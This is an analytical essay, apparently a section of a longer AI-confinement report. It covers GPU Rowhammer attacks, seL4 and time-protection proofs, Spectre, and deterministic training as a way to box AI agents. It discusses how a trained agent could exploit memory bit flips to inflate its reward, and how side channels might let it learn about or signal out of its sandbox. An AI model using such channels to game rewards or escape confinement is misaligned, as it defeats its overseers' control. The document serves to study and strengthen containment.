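A gigabyte contains about 67 million blocks. At GPUHammer's rate of 16 flips per gigabyte, the chance that any block in a gigabyte gets two flips is about two in a million. But the number of double flips grows with the square of the number of flips, so a much stronger attack would defeat ECC.

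Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced such an attack in *GPUThor*. With ECC off, they caused between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards, compared with the 16 to 758 they report for earlier GPU attacks. The 758 figure comes from a test of one card, and Hu and colleagues' average over 16 cards was 1,032, with a maximum of 4,051. On the A6000, GPUThor caused about 110 times as many flips as that average. It also cut the time for a complete takeover of that card's host from 21.9 hours with GPUHammer's method to about a minute.

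On the most vulnerable card, the A5000, the formula predicts about 265 double flips in the quarter-gigabyte that GPUThor tested. GPUThor counted 306, as well as two triple flips.

They then turned ECC on and attacked the A6000 again. In four banks they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not repair, about one per hour. Each stopped every program on the card, which then needed a reset. After nine such errors in one bank, which took less than 18 hours, the card flagged itself as defective. They also caused one silent error, in which three wrong bits matched the pattern of a single error elsewhere, so the ECC "repair" changed a fourth bit. The team used both kinds of error to take control of the host computer, though the detected kind worked only with the IOMMU off. Finding suitable bits took about four days, after which the attack gained control of the memory in less than two minutes.

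The GPUThor researchers could turn ECC on for only one of their four cards, the A6000, because the other three were in a cloud service that did not offer the option. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* incorrectly reports successful takeovers with ECC on for all four.

NVIDIA updated its advice in August 2026. According to OSG (2026), a network that pools computers for research, the company now recommends ECC together with IOMMU protection and says that a driver update alone can't fully fix the problem.

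### Which cards flipped

| Cards | Memory type | Attacks tried | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | All five | Yes |
| RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 | GDDR6 | GPUThor | Yes |
| RTX 3060 | GDDR6 | GeForge | Yes |
| RTX 3080 (laptop) | GDDR6 | GPUHammer, GPUThor | No |
| A10, L4, L40 | GDDR6 | GPUThor | No |
| Workstation cards of the later Ada generation | GDDR6 or GDDR6X (accounts differ) | GDDRHammer, GPUThor | No |
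| RTX 4090 | GDDR6X | GPUThor | No |
| A30, A100 | HBM2, HBM2e | GPUThor on the A30, GPUHammer on the A100 | No |

GDDR memory is common on gaming and workstation cards. The server cards that train large AI models use HBM, which stacks its chips in layers. The GPUThor team left attacks on the newest types, HBM3 and GDDR7, to future work. The Next Web says the team found no bit flips on GDDR7, but the team's list of tested cards doesn't include any with GDDR7.

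A card that shows no bit flips under one attack may still be vulnerable to a better one. In 2025, GPUHammer caused only 16 flips per gigabyte on the A6000, which made the card seem nearly immune. A year later, GPUThor caused about 114,000 per gigabyte on the same model. Stacked memory isn't immune in principle either, since other researchers have caused flips in HBM2, a type of stacked memory, on a test bench.

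Cards of the same model differ too. One of the 17 A6000s that Hu and colleagues tested had no bit flips, and the most vulnerable of the others had 17 times as many per gigabyte as the least vulnerable. Like Thompson's evolved circuit, an exploit that relies on particular weak bits would probably fail on another copy of the same hardware.

### What the attackers had that an agent lacks

All these GPU attacks needed native code on the card and knowledge of which addresses are close together in physical memory. NVIDIA doesn't publish this layout, so the researchers worked it out by experiment. They also had to find the weak bits and arrange for valuable data to land on them. The memory has a built-in defence that refreshes the neighbours of heavily used rows early. The GPUHammer team saw no flips on the A6000 until they designed their accesses to get around this defence.

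The attacks also had to activate memory rows very quickly. In GPUHammer, the most sensitive bit flipped only after about 12,300 activations of a single row within one refresh period (measured at about 22 milliseconds), or more than half a million activations per second. An agent in a game that runs at 60 steps per second makes one or two moves per refresh period, so each move would have to activate the same row thousands of times. Simulators used for training can run much faster, but even at 10,000 steps per second, the agent would make 220 moves per refresh period, and each would have to activate the row 56 times.

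Although 56 is small compared with the millions of operations that one move can set off in a simulator, those operations rarely reach the same row of main memory repeatedly. The more often the simulator reads something, the more likely it is to be in the cache.

Developers also tend to run many copies of a simulated world in a batch on one GPU. One agent's move then changes only a small part of the GPU's work, and the GPU merges many repeated requests for the same data. This merging may have weakened even a deliberate attack. GPUThor suggests it as the reason GeForge caused hardly more bit flips than GPUHammer on the A6000.

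Systems that write GPU kernels are much closer to an attacker's position, since they produce native code and run it on a real card. The Next Web warns that an AI agent's sandbox may run on a vulnerable GPU. But an accidental bit flip in a kernel's data would be more likely to corrupt the kernel's output than to make it run faster. AI agents have already defeated weak defences against Rowhammer when researchers asked them to. The language models in these systems were probably trained on text about Rowhammer, so a model that used it deliberately would hardly be treating it as ordinary physics.

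### Could training reinforce an accidental flip?

None of the GPU experiments involved an agent learning in a simulated world, so the answer has to be inferred from what they showed about the flips. A flip would have to recur, depend on the agent's actions and raise the agent's reward to be reinforced.

Rowhammer flips recur far more reliably than natural memory errors, which occur largely at random. Hu and colleagues' best method flipped six known weak bits in every trial. GPUHammer found that large blocks of data usually occupy the same physical place each time a program runs. A simulator could therefore keep the same number on the same weak bit for weeks. This repeatability disappears if training is spread over many cards, because each card has different weak bits.

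A flip could easily raise the reward if it hit the right number. If a game stores the score as a 32-bit whole number, the score rises by 65,536 points when the seventeenth bit from the right changes from 0 to 1. At the rate GPUThor reached on the A5000, and if the weak bits are evenly spread, about one 32-bit number in 700 contains a weak bit, so about six scores in a batch of 4,096 games would have one. Some of those bits would be in the wrong place or flip in the wrong direction, but finding a useful one is not the main difficulty, at least on that card.

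The hardest condition to meet is that the flip must depend on what the agent does. If the simulator's normal work caused the flip regardless of the agent's actions, training would have no action to reinforce. To cause it, the agent's actions would have to activate the right row thousands of times between refreshes, despite the cache, the batching and the built-in defence. The agent would also get no reward for coming close, because 12,000 activations might leave the bit unchanged where 12,300 would flip it. Sims's creatures could improve gradually by twitching a little faster, but the agent would have to find the whole sequence by chance. Training would then strongly reinforce whatever it had just been doing, but the habit would fade if the flip did not happen again.

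Accidental reinforcement is therefore very unlikely in an ordinary simulator, though not impossible. Suppose it happened in a mining game, where striking one rock over and over made the simulator activate a memory row next to the score. A model-free agent would learn to keep striking that rock. An agent with a world model might learn that the rock holds treasure, and that the treasure appears only after many strikes without a pause. The actual reason would be that a memory refresh during any pause undoes the damage. Nothing in the game would indicate that the treasure was a memory error, and the rock would probably be worthless on another card.

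With ECC on, the card would repair a single flip and the treasure would disappear. A double flip would stop every program on the card. In the tic-tac-toe tournament, a crash counted as a win because only the opponent crashed. Here, a crash would also stop the game, and the agent if it ran on the same card, so the agent would usually have no reward to learn from.

Evolutionary search could benefit more simply from a bit flip that changed a stored design rather than its score. The flip would act as one more mutation, and the search program would copy the changed design if it performed better. Its descendants would inherit an ordinary number that worked on any computer, so they would have benefited from one chance hardware fault without learning to cause it.

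## What a proved operating system and a language sandbox can guarantee

Rowhammer works because some memory chips don't reliably hold what programs store in them. But programs can also affect each other on hardware that works perfectly. This is why it is so hard to solve Lampson's confinement problem, which is how to stop an untrusted program from passing on its user's data. A tax program, for example, has to read its user's income, and cutting it off from the network doesn't stop it from signalling by varying the computer's speed.

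One way to try to confine an agent to a simulated world is to rely on the operating system, which decides what memory each program may use and when it may run. Another is to use a programming language that gives untrusted code no way to refer to anything outside its own data.

### Noninterference

The usual formal version of confinement is noninterference. Divide the programs on a machine into High, which holds a secret, and Low, which must not learn it. Let *s* be the secret, *x* the rest of the machine's starting state, and *L*(*s*, *x*) everything that Low observes from then on. High does not interfere with Low if

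*L*(*s*, *x*) = *L*(*s*′, *x*) for all *s*, *s*′ and *x*.

In words, if someone runs the machine twice and changes only the secret, Low must observe exactly the same things both times.

Suppose two programs, High and Low, take turns on one processor, and High's secret is a single bit. High reads through a large table in its own memory if the bit is 1 and does nothing if it is 0. Low then adds up a hundred numbers of its own and records the total, which is the same in both cases. Noninterference therefore holds if Low observes only the values in its memory. But when the bit is 1, High's table has pushed Low's numbers out of the cache, so the addition takes longer. If Low can also read a clock, noninterference fails, even though neither program has sent a message or broken a rule.

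A proof of noninterference therefore covers only the kinds of observation that its model includes, and only leaks in one direction. For an inward leak, the agent is Low and the state of the machine, *z*, is the secret. The earlier condition that *z* must not affect *o* or *r* is noninterference in this direction. For an outward leak, the agent is High and everyone outside the simulation is Low.

### What the seL4 proofs cover

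seL4 is a microkernel, a small operating-system core that controls memory and processor time and leaves almost everything else to ordinary programs. (It has nothing to do with the GPU programs that are also called kernels.) As Sillitoe (2026) notes in *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis*, it was the first operating-system kernel with a proof that its code does what its specification requires. The proofs run to well over a million lines, according to Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, and software checks nearly every step that people wrote.

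The proofs form a chain. The top level consists of statements about security. The levels below it are an abstract description of what each request to the kernel does, a more detailed version of that description, the C code, and the binary code that the processor runs. Each proof shows that a lower level does only what the level above allows. Together they establish that a program cannot read or change another program's memory without permission. They also rule out storage channels, in which one program leaves information in some part of the machine's state and another reads it later, as long as the kernel accounts for that state.

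The kernel's design makes this easier. After start-up, seL4 never sets aside memory for its own use. A program that has the kernel create something must supply the memory for the kernel's records of it. If the first program to run splits the free memory between two other programs, most of the kernel's records are split the same way.

A correct program can still leak secrets, which makes secrecy harder to prove than correctness. For example, the specification for a random number function might require only that it return an integer. Code that returns a user's password, encoded as an integer, meets that specification. The seL4 team avoided this problem by specifying every observable result exactly, so the code cannot choose one that depends on a secret.

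They could not do the same for time. The model behind the proofs records what is in memory after each step but not how long the step took. In the two-program example, both runs look identical to Low in such a model, so a proof of noninterference would succeed even though a Low program with a clock could still learn the bit. In *Can We Prove Time Protection?*, Heiser, Klein and Murray (2019) acknowledge that the seL4 verification "has no concept of time" and so cannot support any claim about timing channels. Sillitoe lists further limits as of July 2026: the start-up code is unverified, the model of caches is abstract, and verification for multicore processors is still in progress.

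### Time protection

Memory protection prevents programs from using each other's memory. In 2018 Ge and colleagues proposed a counterpart, time protection, to prevent programs from affecting each other's speed. The programs in the example interfered because they used the same cache. An operating system can prevent this by giving each program its own part of the cache, or by resetting the cache before the next program runs.

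Dividing a cache requires no special hardware if the cache is large enough. Pages of memory that compete for the same places in the cache have the same "colour". For a cache of size *S* that can hold a given piece of data in *w* places, and pages of size *P*, the number of colours is

*S* / (*w* · *P*).

The Intel processor in Ge and colleagues' tests has a 256-kilobyte second-level cache with *w* = 8. With the usual 4-kilobyte pages, this cache has eight colours, so the operating system can give four to each of two programs. The first-level data cache also has *w* = 8 but holds only 32 kilobytes, so it has one colour and the operating system cannot divide it this way.

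Time protection therefore empties the first-level caches and resets the predictors that record what earlier programs did whenever the processor switches between programs that must stay apart. Emptying a cache takes longer if the previous program changed a lot of data, and this delay could carry a message, so the system waits until a fixed time, set for the slowest case, before starting the next program.

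The operating system is shared too, and one program's requests can leave traces in the cache that another program detects. Ge and colleagues gave each program its own copy of the seL4 kernel. The copies still shared a little data, so they tried to make access to it follow a fixed pattern. They also blocked interrupts, the signals devices send when they need the processor to respond, except those belonging to the running program, so that one program could not arrange for a device to interrupt another.

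They measured each leak as the average number of bits a receiver could learn from one signal. With a shared kernel on the Intel processor, a sender could pass 0.79 bits every two milliseconds, or 395 bits per second. With separate kernel copies, the figure fell to 0.0006 bits per signal. The leak through the first-level data cache fell from 4 bits to about the same negligible level. But the second-level cache still leaked 0.05 bits, down from 2.7. The likely cause was the processor's prefetcher, which loads data before a program requests it. Turning off the prefetcher reduced the leak to 0.0064 bits.

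The protection had a fairly small effect on speed. A switch between programs took about 30 microseconds on the Intel processor, compared with less than one without protection and 271 if the system emptied every cache. Programs typically run for 10 milliseconds or more between switches, so switching takes at most 0.3% of the time. Giving each program a smaller share of the cache had a larger effect. Ge and colleagues took the benchmark programs that this had slowed most and least, and ran each with half the cache and a hostile program on the same core. On the Intel processor, they slowed down by 5.5% and 0.1% respectively. On an Arm processor, one slowed down by 0.3% and the other ran 2% faster, because the hostile program could no longer push its data out of the cache.

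### A proof without exact times

These measurements can reveal a leak but cannot prove that none remains. A proof seems hopeless at first, because chip makers don't publish exactly how long each instruction takes in each situation. Heiser and colleagues argue that a proof doesn't need this information. Let *m* be the part of the hardware's state that affects how long a step takes. The duration is then

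*t* = *f*(*m*),

where *f* can be any fixed function. If the operating system has divided and reset the hardware correctly, *m* contains nothing that depends on High's secret. It is therefore the same in both runs, and so is *t*, whatever *f* is. The proof only has to show that the system divides and resets the right things at the right times, and the seL4 team already knew how to prove statements of that kind.

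This argument assumes that the hardware provides ways to divide or reset its state, that these work correctly, and that they cover all the state that affects timing. Hyperthreading, in which two programs run on one core at the same time, breaks the first assumption because no mainstream chip can divide a core's resources between them. Heiser and colleagues conclude that programs that must be isolated from each other should never run on the same core at the same time. They also leave out the connections between cores. Two programs on different cores can compete for the same connection, and no mainstream chip can fully prevent one from detecting the other's traffic.

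Buckley and colleagues turned the argument into a computer-checked proof in 2023. Processors reorder memory reads and writes, so the researchers did not know the exact order of access. They therefore recorded every address the kernel might touch during a step and proved their result for every possible order of access to those addresses. If the kernel might read any entry in a table, for example, the record can include the whole table. Listing extra addresses does no harm as long as every address belongs to the running program.

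Buckley and colleagues proved that if a kernel protects stored data, touches only permitted addresses and switches between programs correctly, then the hardware state that the running program can observe contains no secrets from other programs. The theorem covers a single core without hyperthreading, running programs that are not allowed to communicate at all. They had not yet proved that seL4's C code meets the conditions.

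The theorem also requires a stronger contract between hardware and software than chip makers normally offer. The hardware must be able to reset everything inside the core to a fixed state, keep the colours of the outer caches apart, and wait until an exact time. There must also be a known limit on how long its slowest operations take. Researchers at ETH Zurich had built a suitable reset instruction, called fence.t, into an open-source processor core. It increased the chip area by 0.4% and took no longer than emptying the first-level data cache.

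Work on the proof exposed a mistake that the earlier measurements had missed. Ge and colleagues had loaded the kernel's remaining shared data into the cache at every switch, believing this left the cache in a predictable state. Buckley and colleagues found that no series of ordinary reads and writes can guarantee this unless one knows the chip's rule for discarding cached data. They concluded that the system could avoid the problem by sharing only data that it always reads in the same order.

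### Where the proof stands in 2026

The work stopped when its funding ran out and restarted in 2025. Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection?*, reported in September that the proof for seL4's abstract description was still in progress. The 2023 method had required changes to that description in more than 125 places. Many older proofs assumed that reading memory changes nothing, but under this method each read changed the record of touched addresses. More than 685 proofs were still broken after some repairs. The new method fixes the permitted addresses in advance and proves that the kernel never holds a reference to anything outside them. According to the seL4 Summit (2026) programme, this removed the main cause of the breakages.

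seL4 therefore still has no complete proof against timing channels, and ordinary computers could not meet its conditions anyway. On their project's web page, Ge and colleagues say that complete time protection is impossible on present hardware. A group that works on RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions, is considering whether to add fence.t.

Total isolation would also be of little use to someone training an agent, since at least the results have to come out. Sison shows why even one-way communication is difficult. If one program writes to shared memory and another only reads it, the reading can push data out of the cache. This changes how fast the writer runs, so the writer can detect that its message was read. Similarly, an engineer reading an agent's log could send a faint signal back into the sandbox, though the agent would notice only if its observations or reward depended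 on timing.

A student in Sison's group tested several remedies. Copying the data to separate memory closed the channel but added 19% to 34% overhead per page. Reserving cache colours for shared memory wasted space, because a typical Arm board has only sixteen. Preloading the shared data into the cache did not stop the leak when there was too much data. The group is now working with an experimental cache that can reset one section at a time.

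### A language as a sandbox

Web browsers routinely run programs written by strangers. Most are in JavaScript, which has no way to name a memory address. A program can use only the objects it has received or created, and the browser checks each use. If a program tries to read the twelfth item in a list of ten, the browser doesn't return whatever is stored next to the list. In principle, a language like this can keep programs apart even when they run in the same process and share one set of memory addresses.

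Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues (2019) worked on V8, Google's engine for running JavaScript in Chrome. In *Spectre is here to stay*, they concluded that a language sandbox can no longer protect secrets, and they traced the problem to what happens when one machine simulates another.

They treat a processor as a simulator. Its manual describes a simple machine that carries out one instruction after another, and the chip imitates that machine with the help of caches, predictors and other shortcuts. Let σ be a state of the simple machine and μ a state of the real one. A function *R* gives the simple state that a real state stands for:

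*R*(μ) = σ.

Many real states correspond to the same simple state, because the cache's contents can differ while every value in memory stays the same. The simulation is correct if the real machine always reaches a state that corresponds to the right simple one.

A side channel can exist even when the simulation is correct. Suppose a program receives a secret bit, does some work and then erases the bit. The simple machine ends in the same state σ whatever the bit was, but the real machine ends in μ₀ if it was 0 and μ₁ if it was 1. If later code runs faster from μ₀ than from μ₁, timing that code reveals the bit. This requires only a simulator that takes shortcuts and a way to measure the time they save, so it can happen without randomness or faults.

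The model fits simulated worlds just as well. In the ball game with thick air, σ would be the positions of the balls and the paddle, and μ would be the full state of the computer that draws them. The agent had no clock, but it got some information about μ from the late pictures.

### Why a coarser clock is not enough

Giving programs only a coarse clock doesn't reliably hide small timing differences, because a program can repeat an operation until the differences add up. Finding data in the fastest cache instead of the next one saves about nine processor cycles, or 3 nanoseconds at 3 GHz. The clocks that languages offer often tick only once every 1,000 nanoseconds, but a few hundred repetitions can produce a difference of a whole tick. Mcilroy and colleagues argue that this works for nearly every hardware shortcut, because a shortcut is worth building only if it keeps saving time however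 long a program runs. A system could cancel the savings by making programs wait, but then the shortcuts would be pointless.

The argument assumes that the program has a roughly accurate clock. Ge and colleagues note that denying programs access to real time would also stop timing channels, but they consider this feasible only in extremely constrained situations. A simulated world that advances in fixed steps might be one such situation, and proposals for deterministic execution build on this possibility.

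### Spectre

Before 2018, defenders could assume that a side channel exposed only data that a program was using, so they could concentrate on a few sensitive programs, such as those that handle encryption keys. Spectre invalidated that assumption. A processor may wrongly guess that a safety check will succeed and read forbidden data before the check finishes. It then discards the result, but traces of the data can remain in the cache.

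A language sandbox consists largely of such checks. The V8 team wrote test programs that could read any data in their own process, including data that no program was using at the time. The programs read more than a kilobyte per second in C++ and more than 10 bytes per second in JavaScript with a coarse clock. The language still protects data from tampering, because the processor discards the results of wrong guesses and a program therefore cannot use Spectre to change another program's data.

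The V8 team then tried to repair the sandbox. Stopping the processor from guessing at any branch in a program made a JavaScript benchmark 2.8 times slower. Methods that forced bad requests back within bounds caused smaller slowdowns, of 10% to 19%, but each covered only some kinds of attack. The team found no workable software defence against one variant, in which the processor reads old data before an earlier write has replaced it. Such protections are also easy to remove by mistake, because they seem to do nothing in normal operation. An engineer improving V8's compiler once removed some without realising it.

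Chrome at first shipped some of these defences, made its clocks coarser, and turned off a kind of shared memory that programs could use as a clock. It then switched to site isolation, which puts code from different websites in different processes, so that a page cannot read another site's data within its own process. Chrome now relies on the operating system and the processor, rather than the language, to keep sites' data apart. Site isolation does not remove timing channels, because ordinary operating systems lack time protection. Mcilroy and colleagues did not study attacks between processes.

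The V8 result limits what a sandbox's designer can promise, but it doesn't show that an agent would find such an attack by trial and error. The attackers needed detailed knowledge of both the processor and V8, could write their code freely, and often had to repeat an attack many times.

### What current processors still leak

In *Systematic Assessment of Cache Timing Vulnerabilities on RISC-V Processors*, Austa, Mühlberg and Dricot (2025) tested three commercial processor cores for 88 known timing weaknesses in the first-level cache. The abstract gives the number of weaknesses shared by all three cores as 58 (65.9%), but the introduction gives it as 39. Both figures are high, although Austa and colleagues consider most of the weaknesses hard to exploit in practice.

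Newer designs move some of the protection into hardware. *dfence*, by Davoli, Grégoire and colleagues (2026), adds an instruction that holds back a chosen value until the processor has confirmed its predictions. On a research processor, the instruction slowed cryptographic programs by less than 1% on average. A software defence that protects every branch slows a standard set of benchmark programs by about 150%.

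CHERI, another hardware design, attaches limits to every reference to memory, and the processor blocks access outside them. Song, Bognar and colleagues (2026), in *SCHERI*, found that secrets can still leak when such a processor runs instructions early, based on a prediction that they will be needed. They demonstrated two working attacks on the prototype of BLACKOUT, an earlier extension meant to prevent such leaks. They then designed a replacement and proved it secure in a mathematical model.

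The proof of SCHERI covers programs already written to keep secrets out of their timing, and it shows that the processor's speculative execution does not undo this work. That is valuable for encryption software, but it offers little protection against outward leaks from an untrusted agent, which has no reason to write its programs this way. To stop an agent from signalling through its timing, the system would have to enforce isolation without the agent's cooperation, as time protection is meant to do.

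### Guarantees and assumptions

| What isolation can guarantee | What this assumes | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A program cannot read or change another's memory without permission, or pass on data through state the kernel knows about | The hardware follows its specification, the start-up code works, and the system uses one core | Complete seL4 proofs down to binary code |
| One program's secrets do not affect another's speed | The system can divide or reset all hardware state that affects timing; one core, no hyperthreading, known worst-case delays and no communication between the programs | Conditional proof in 2023; proof for seL4 still in progress |
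| Code in a safe language cannot change data outside its reach | The compiler and the software that runs the code are correct | Spectre does not break this guarantee |
| Code in a safe language cannot read data outside its reach | The processor never guesses ahead, or leaves no traces that the code can measure | False on most current processors for data in the same process |
| A program that keeps secrets out of its timing still does so when the processor guesses ahead | Special hardware, and a complete list of the operations whose timing can reveal data | Proofs for models of new designs, and early prototypes |

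None of these proofs covers power use, heat, radio emission or sound. Buckley and colleagues exclude them because an attacker generally needs to be at or near the machine to measure them. This is reasonable for many attacks over a network, but physical effects can also affect timing. Many processors change their speed with their power use, so a program's data can affect how long its work takes. Davoli and colleagues leave this effect out of their analysis and recommend turning off the speed adjustment when a program handles secrets.

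The proofs also don't cover faulty chips. The seL4 proofs show that only the kernel can change the tables that control access to memory, assuming that memory keeps what the kernel writes there. A Rowhammer attack that flips a bit in one of those tables violates that assumption and could give a program access that the kernel never granted.

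## The proposal to block inward leaks by making the computation deterministic

Time protection lets a program keep its clock but tries to make the clock uninformative. Another approach removes the clock and everything else that could make two runs of the same program differ. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes as davidad, proposed this in late 2022 in a short post, *Side-channels*. He accepts the common advice that side channels are inevitable for leaks out of a computation, but argues that engineers can stop leaks into one.

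### An agent inside a function

A deterministic function always gives the same result for the same inputs, so if a computer evaluates it correctly, the result can't depend on the computer's temperature, location or owner. If an agent's whole training is such a function, everything the agent observes and becomes is a value the function computes. None of it can depend on those facts, so the agent can't learn them. According to davidad, the agent could at most infer that its operator has enough computing power to run it. He doubts even that, because the operator might have found a shortcut.

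In the earlier notation, *z* affects neither *o* nor *r*, which is noninterference with the machine as High and the agent as Low. This conclusion follows almost from the definition, so a commenter on the post called the argument "a bit circular." The criticism is fair, but the argument is still useful because it replaces an open-ended search for side channels with the test of rerunning the computation under different conditions and comparing every bit.

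Making the computation deterministic protects only against inward leaks. People outside can still measure the computer's heat, sound and timing, and the agent can still influence anyone who reads its output. If those readers then change the training, their choices become an input that nobody fixed in advance.

Davidad would "bet the farm" that an AI built for one task could not learn any virology through side channels if developers met two conditions. The first is a sandbox with no clock, no network, no randomness and error-correcting memory. A learning agent needs random choices to explore, but a program can generate random-looking numbers from a fixed starting value, which counts as one of the inputs. The second condition is that the training data would be just as likely in a universe with different physics and quite different designers. Self-play in the board game Go meets this condition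 because the rules are the only data, but text from the web does not. Davidad doesn't expect AI companies to meet either condition by default.

*I’ve updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy*, a post from 25 December 2022, goes further and puts the probability that the AI learns anything through side channels at zero. ("Boxing" means confining an AI to a sandbox.) The post argues that once developers have removed the sources of nondeterminism, only random hardware errors remain, and that by the No Free Lunch theorem nobody can learn from a world in which all data are equally likely.

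### Rounding that reveals the machine

One objection is that even deterministic code can reveal what it runs on. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Splitting a sum among eight processor cores changes the order of the additions, so the last digits of the result can reveal the split. The number of bits in each number and the way the machine handles very small numbers are further clues.

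Davidad replies that binary numbers are a natural choice for anyone who builds computers, and he expects at least 10% of alien computers to treat very small numbers as ours do. The commenter answers that every such choice still reveals a few bits of information. A feature shared by one design in ten provides 3.3 bits, and ten independent features of this kind would pick out one design in ten billion.

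Both points can be true, because the rounding rules are part of the function. An agent that works them out learns something about its designers' habits, but nothing about the machine's current state or about viruses.

Rounding can reveal a great deal to a skilled investigator. In *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) worked out the order of operations in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed library for multiplying matrices, and reproduced its results bit for bit on three types of GPU. But they were free to run any experiment, measured the programs during execution, and knew what they were looking for. An agent in a driving game sees at most the final digits of a few positions.

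The objection also shows that "deterministic" can mean two things. Let *d* be the machine's fixed design and *c* its temporary condition, such as its load or temperature, so that *z* = (*d*, *c*). If a program gives the same result every time on one type of machine, the result does not depend on *c*, but it may still depend on *d*. To remove the dependence on *d* as well, the program must produce identical bits on every type of machine.

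In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) achieved this for training with 4-bit numbers. Their method avoids rounding in the middle of a sum, so the order of additions doesn't affect the result. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA chips and got the same bits on both, so the model could not have learned from rounding which company made its chip.

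### Parallel work and busy servers

Large AI systems run on thousands of processors, which may finish in a different order each time. Davidad concedes that a fixed order makes some of them wait. But he claims that developers of very large models already accept this waiting, and that a company that cared could make GPU training deterministic with no noticeable loss of speed.

Common GPU software is not deterministic by default. When many parts of a chip add to the same total as they finish, the order of the additions can vary, which changes the rounding. *DASH* (2026) reports that ten repetitions of the same training calculation differed by up to a few ten-thousandths on average, while a version with a fixed order gave identical results.

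For language models that serve the public, the main cause is different. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), traces most of the variation to changes in server load. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that a server processes a user's request in a batch with other people's requests, and that the batch size affects how the chip splits up its sums. Other people's requests can therefore change a model's answer. This is an inward leak, though it affects the model's own arithmetic rather than what the model observes. It would reach an agent's observations if a neural network on such a server were simulating the agent's world.

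Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, define inference as deterministic if two requests with the same prompt and random seed produce identical bits, whatever else the server is doing. This definition resembles noninterference. They tested vLLM, a widely used serving program. With default settings, a Llama model gave identical results in only 177 of 296 comparisons that varied the batch. vLLM's "batch-invariant" mode raised this to all 296, but with a Gemma model the same mode gave identical results in only 193 or 242 of 296, depending on the attention software.

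Qin and colleagues then built a server and proved that it meets their definition, assuming the compiler and some other components work correctly. The server passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models.

Official settings for determinism can also fail. On NVIDIA's GH200 chips, *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) found that a repeated run matched the first at only 30% of positions in the text, and PyTorch's deterministic mode did not fix this. The cause was one routine in an NVIDIA library. Turning it off made every position match and did not slow the program. A developer who turned on the deterministic mode without comparing runs would have missed the problem.

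### What determinism costs

Davidad's forecast about speed has held up fairly well for repeatable results on one type of machine. DeepSeek made its training and inference deterministic from end to end, with "minimal performance overhead" according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). In *EigenAI* (2026), deterministic inference added about 1.8% to response times, and the outputs stayed identical even when unrelated work ran on the same GPUs.

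The slowdown from making a computation deterministic depends heavily on the software. In language models, it is often largest for attention, the step that relates the words of a text to one another. *FoldAttention* (2026) reports that the deterministic modes of two standard attention programs take 19% and 24% longer than the normal modes. With the paper's own method, a whole training step took within 0.5% of the usual time, and three separate runs of 2,000 steps produced identical models.

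Determinism can slow servers that mix requests much more. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a server's total output fell by 56% when one request that required determinism joined ten that did not, because the whole batch had to use the slower programs. *CoRun* (2026) instead keeps the shape of each batch fixed, and handles 15% to 324% more work than servers that use batch-invariant programs.

Making different makers' chips produce identical results still slows training considerably. Rhyner and colleagues' method added 11.8% to 60.5% to the time of a training step on larger inputs. They cite an earlier system that took 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as ordinary training. Developers can therefore keep the machine's temporary state out of the results with fairly little overhead, but hiding its design adds more.

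### Spectre and hidden clocks

A commenter offered Spectre as a counterexample, since it lets sandboxed code read data from outside the sandbox. Davidad replied that such code needs a clock, or something else that varies from run to run, to detect the traces Spectre leaves in the cache. Without one, the traces cannot change any value the program computes. He pointed to the small programs that run on blockchains, whose designers have already removed every source of variation because thousands of computers have to agree on the results.

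The reply is sound, but it depends on finding all the clocks, including those the agent never sees. GPU software often includes an autotuner, which times several versions of a calculation and keeps the fastest. Yang and colleagues warn that these versions may round differently, as do Rhyner and colleagues. Load on the GPU could therefore change which version the autotuner picks, and with it the results, even if neither the agent nor the simulator reads a clock. Qin and colleagues' server avoids this by fixing every choice in advance and refusing to run a calculation that has no approved version.

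Error-correcting memory adds another timing effect. Ferreira, Levy and colleagues explain in *Understanding the Effects of DRAM Correctable Error Logging at Scale* that an ordinary processor takes time to correct and record each memory error, which delays the program. The delay is harmless if nothing measures time, but a training script that abandons any game after ten seconds does measure it. The "no clock" requirement therefore has to cover all software that can affect the agent.

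### Wrong answers from faulty hardware

A deterministic program can still run on a computer that makes mistakes. Another commenter listed cosmic rays, processor bugs and heat among the causes, and argued that a single exploitable fault would be enough.

In reply, Davidad cites a US government study that found 0.2 to 20 memory faults per billion device-hours in large computing clusters. He estimates that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took 1 to 3 million device-hours. Multiplying the two gives between 0.0002 and 0.06 expected faults for the whole run, so he concludes that an agent inside it "probably gets zero bits" from memory faults.

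His figure for GPT-3 is about right. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly 300 GPU-years, or about 2.6 million hours. But his estimate probably mixes two kinds of device-hour. *Memory Errors in Modern Systems* (Sridharan, DeBardeleben and colleagues, 2015), for example, counts each memory chip as a "device", and the supercomputer Cielo had 128 chips in each of its 8,944 nodes. If each GPU counted as 128 chips, davidad's estimate would rise to between 0.03 and 8 faults.

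Recent training runs have had far more errors. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, and 54 days of that run used about 21 million GPU-hours.

| Errors that interrupted Llama 3 training | Number in 54 days | Per billion GPU-hours | Compared with davidad's highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory errors that ECC could not repair | 72 | about 3,400 | 170 times |
| Silent data corruption | 6 | about 280 | 14 times |

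The count of memory errors comes from *RangeGuard* (2026). These errors stopped the job, so the model probably learned nothing from them. Silent data corruption, in which hardware returns a wrong result without warning, is more relevant to an inward leak. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports the figure of six, which includes only the cases that somebody noticed.

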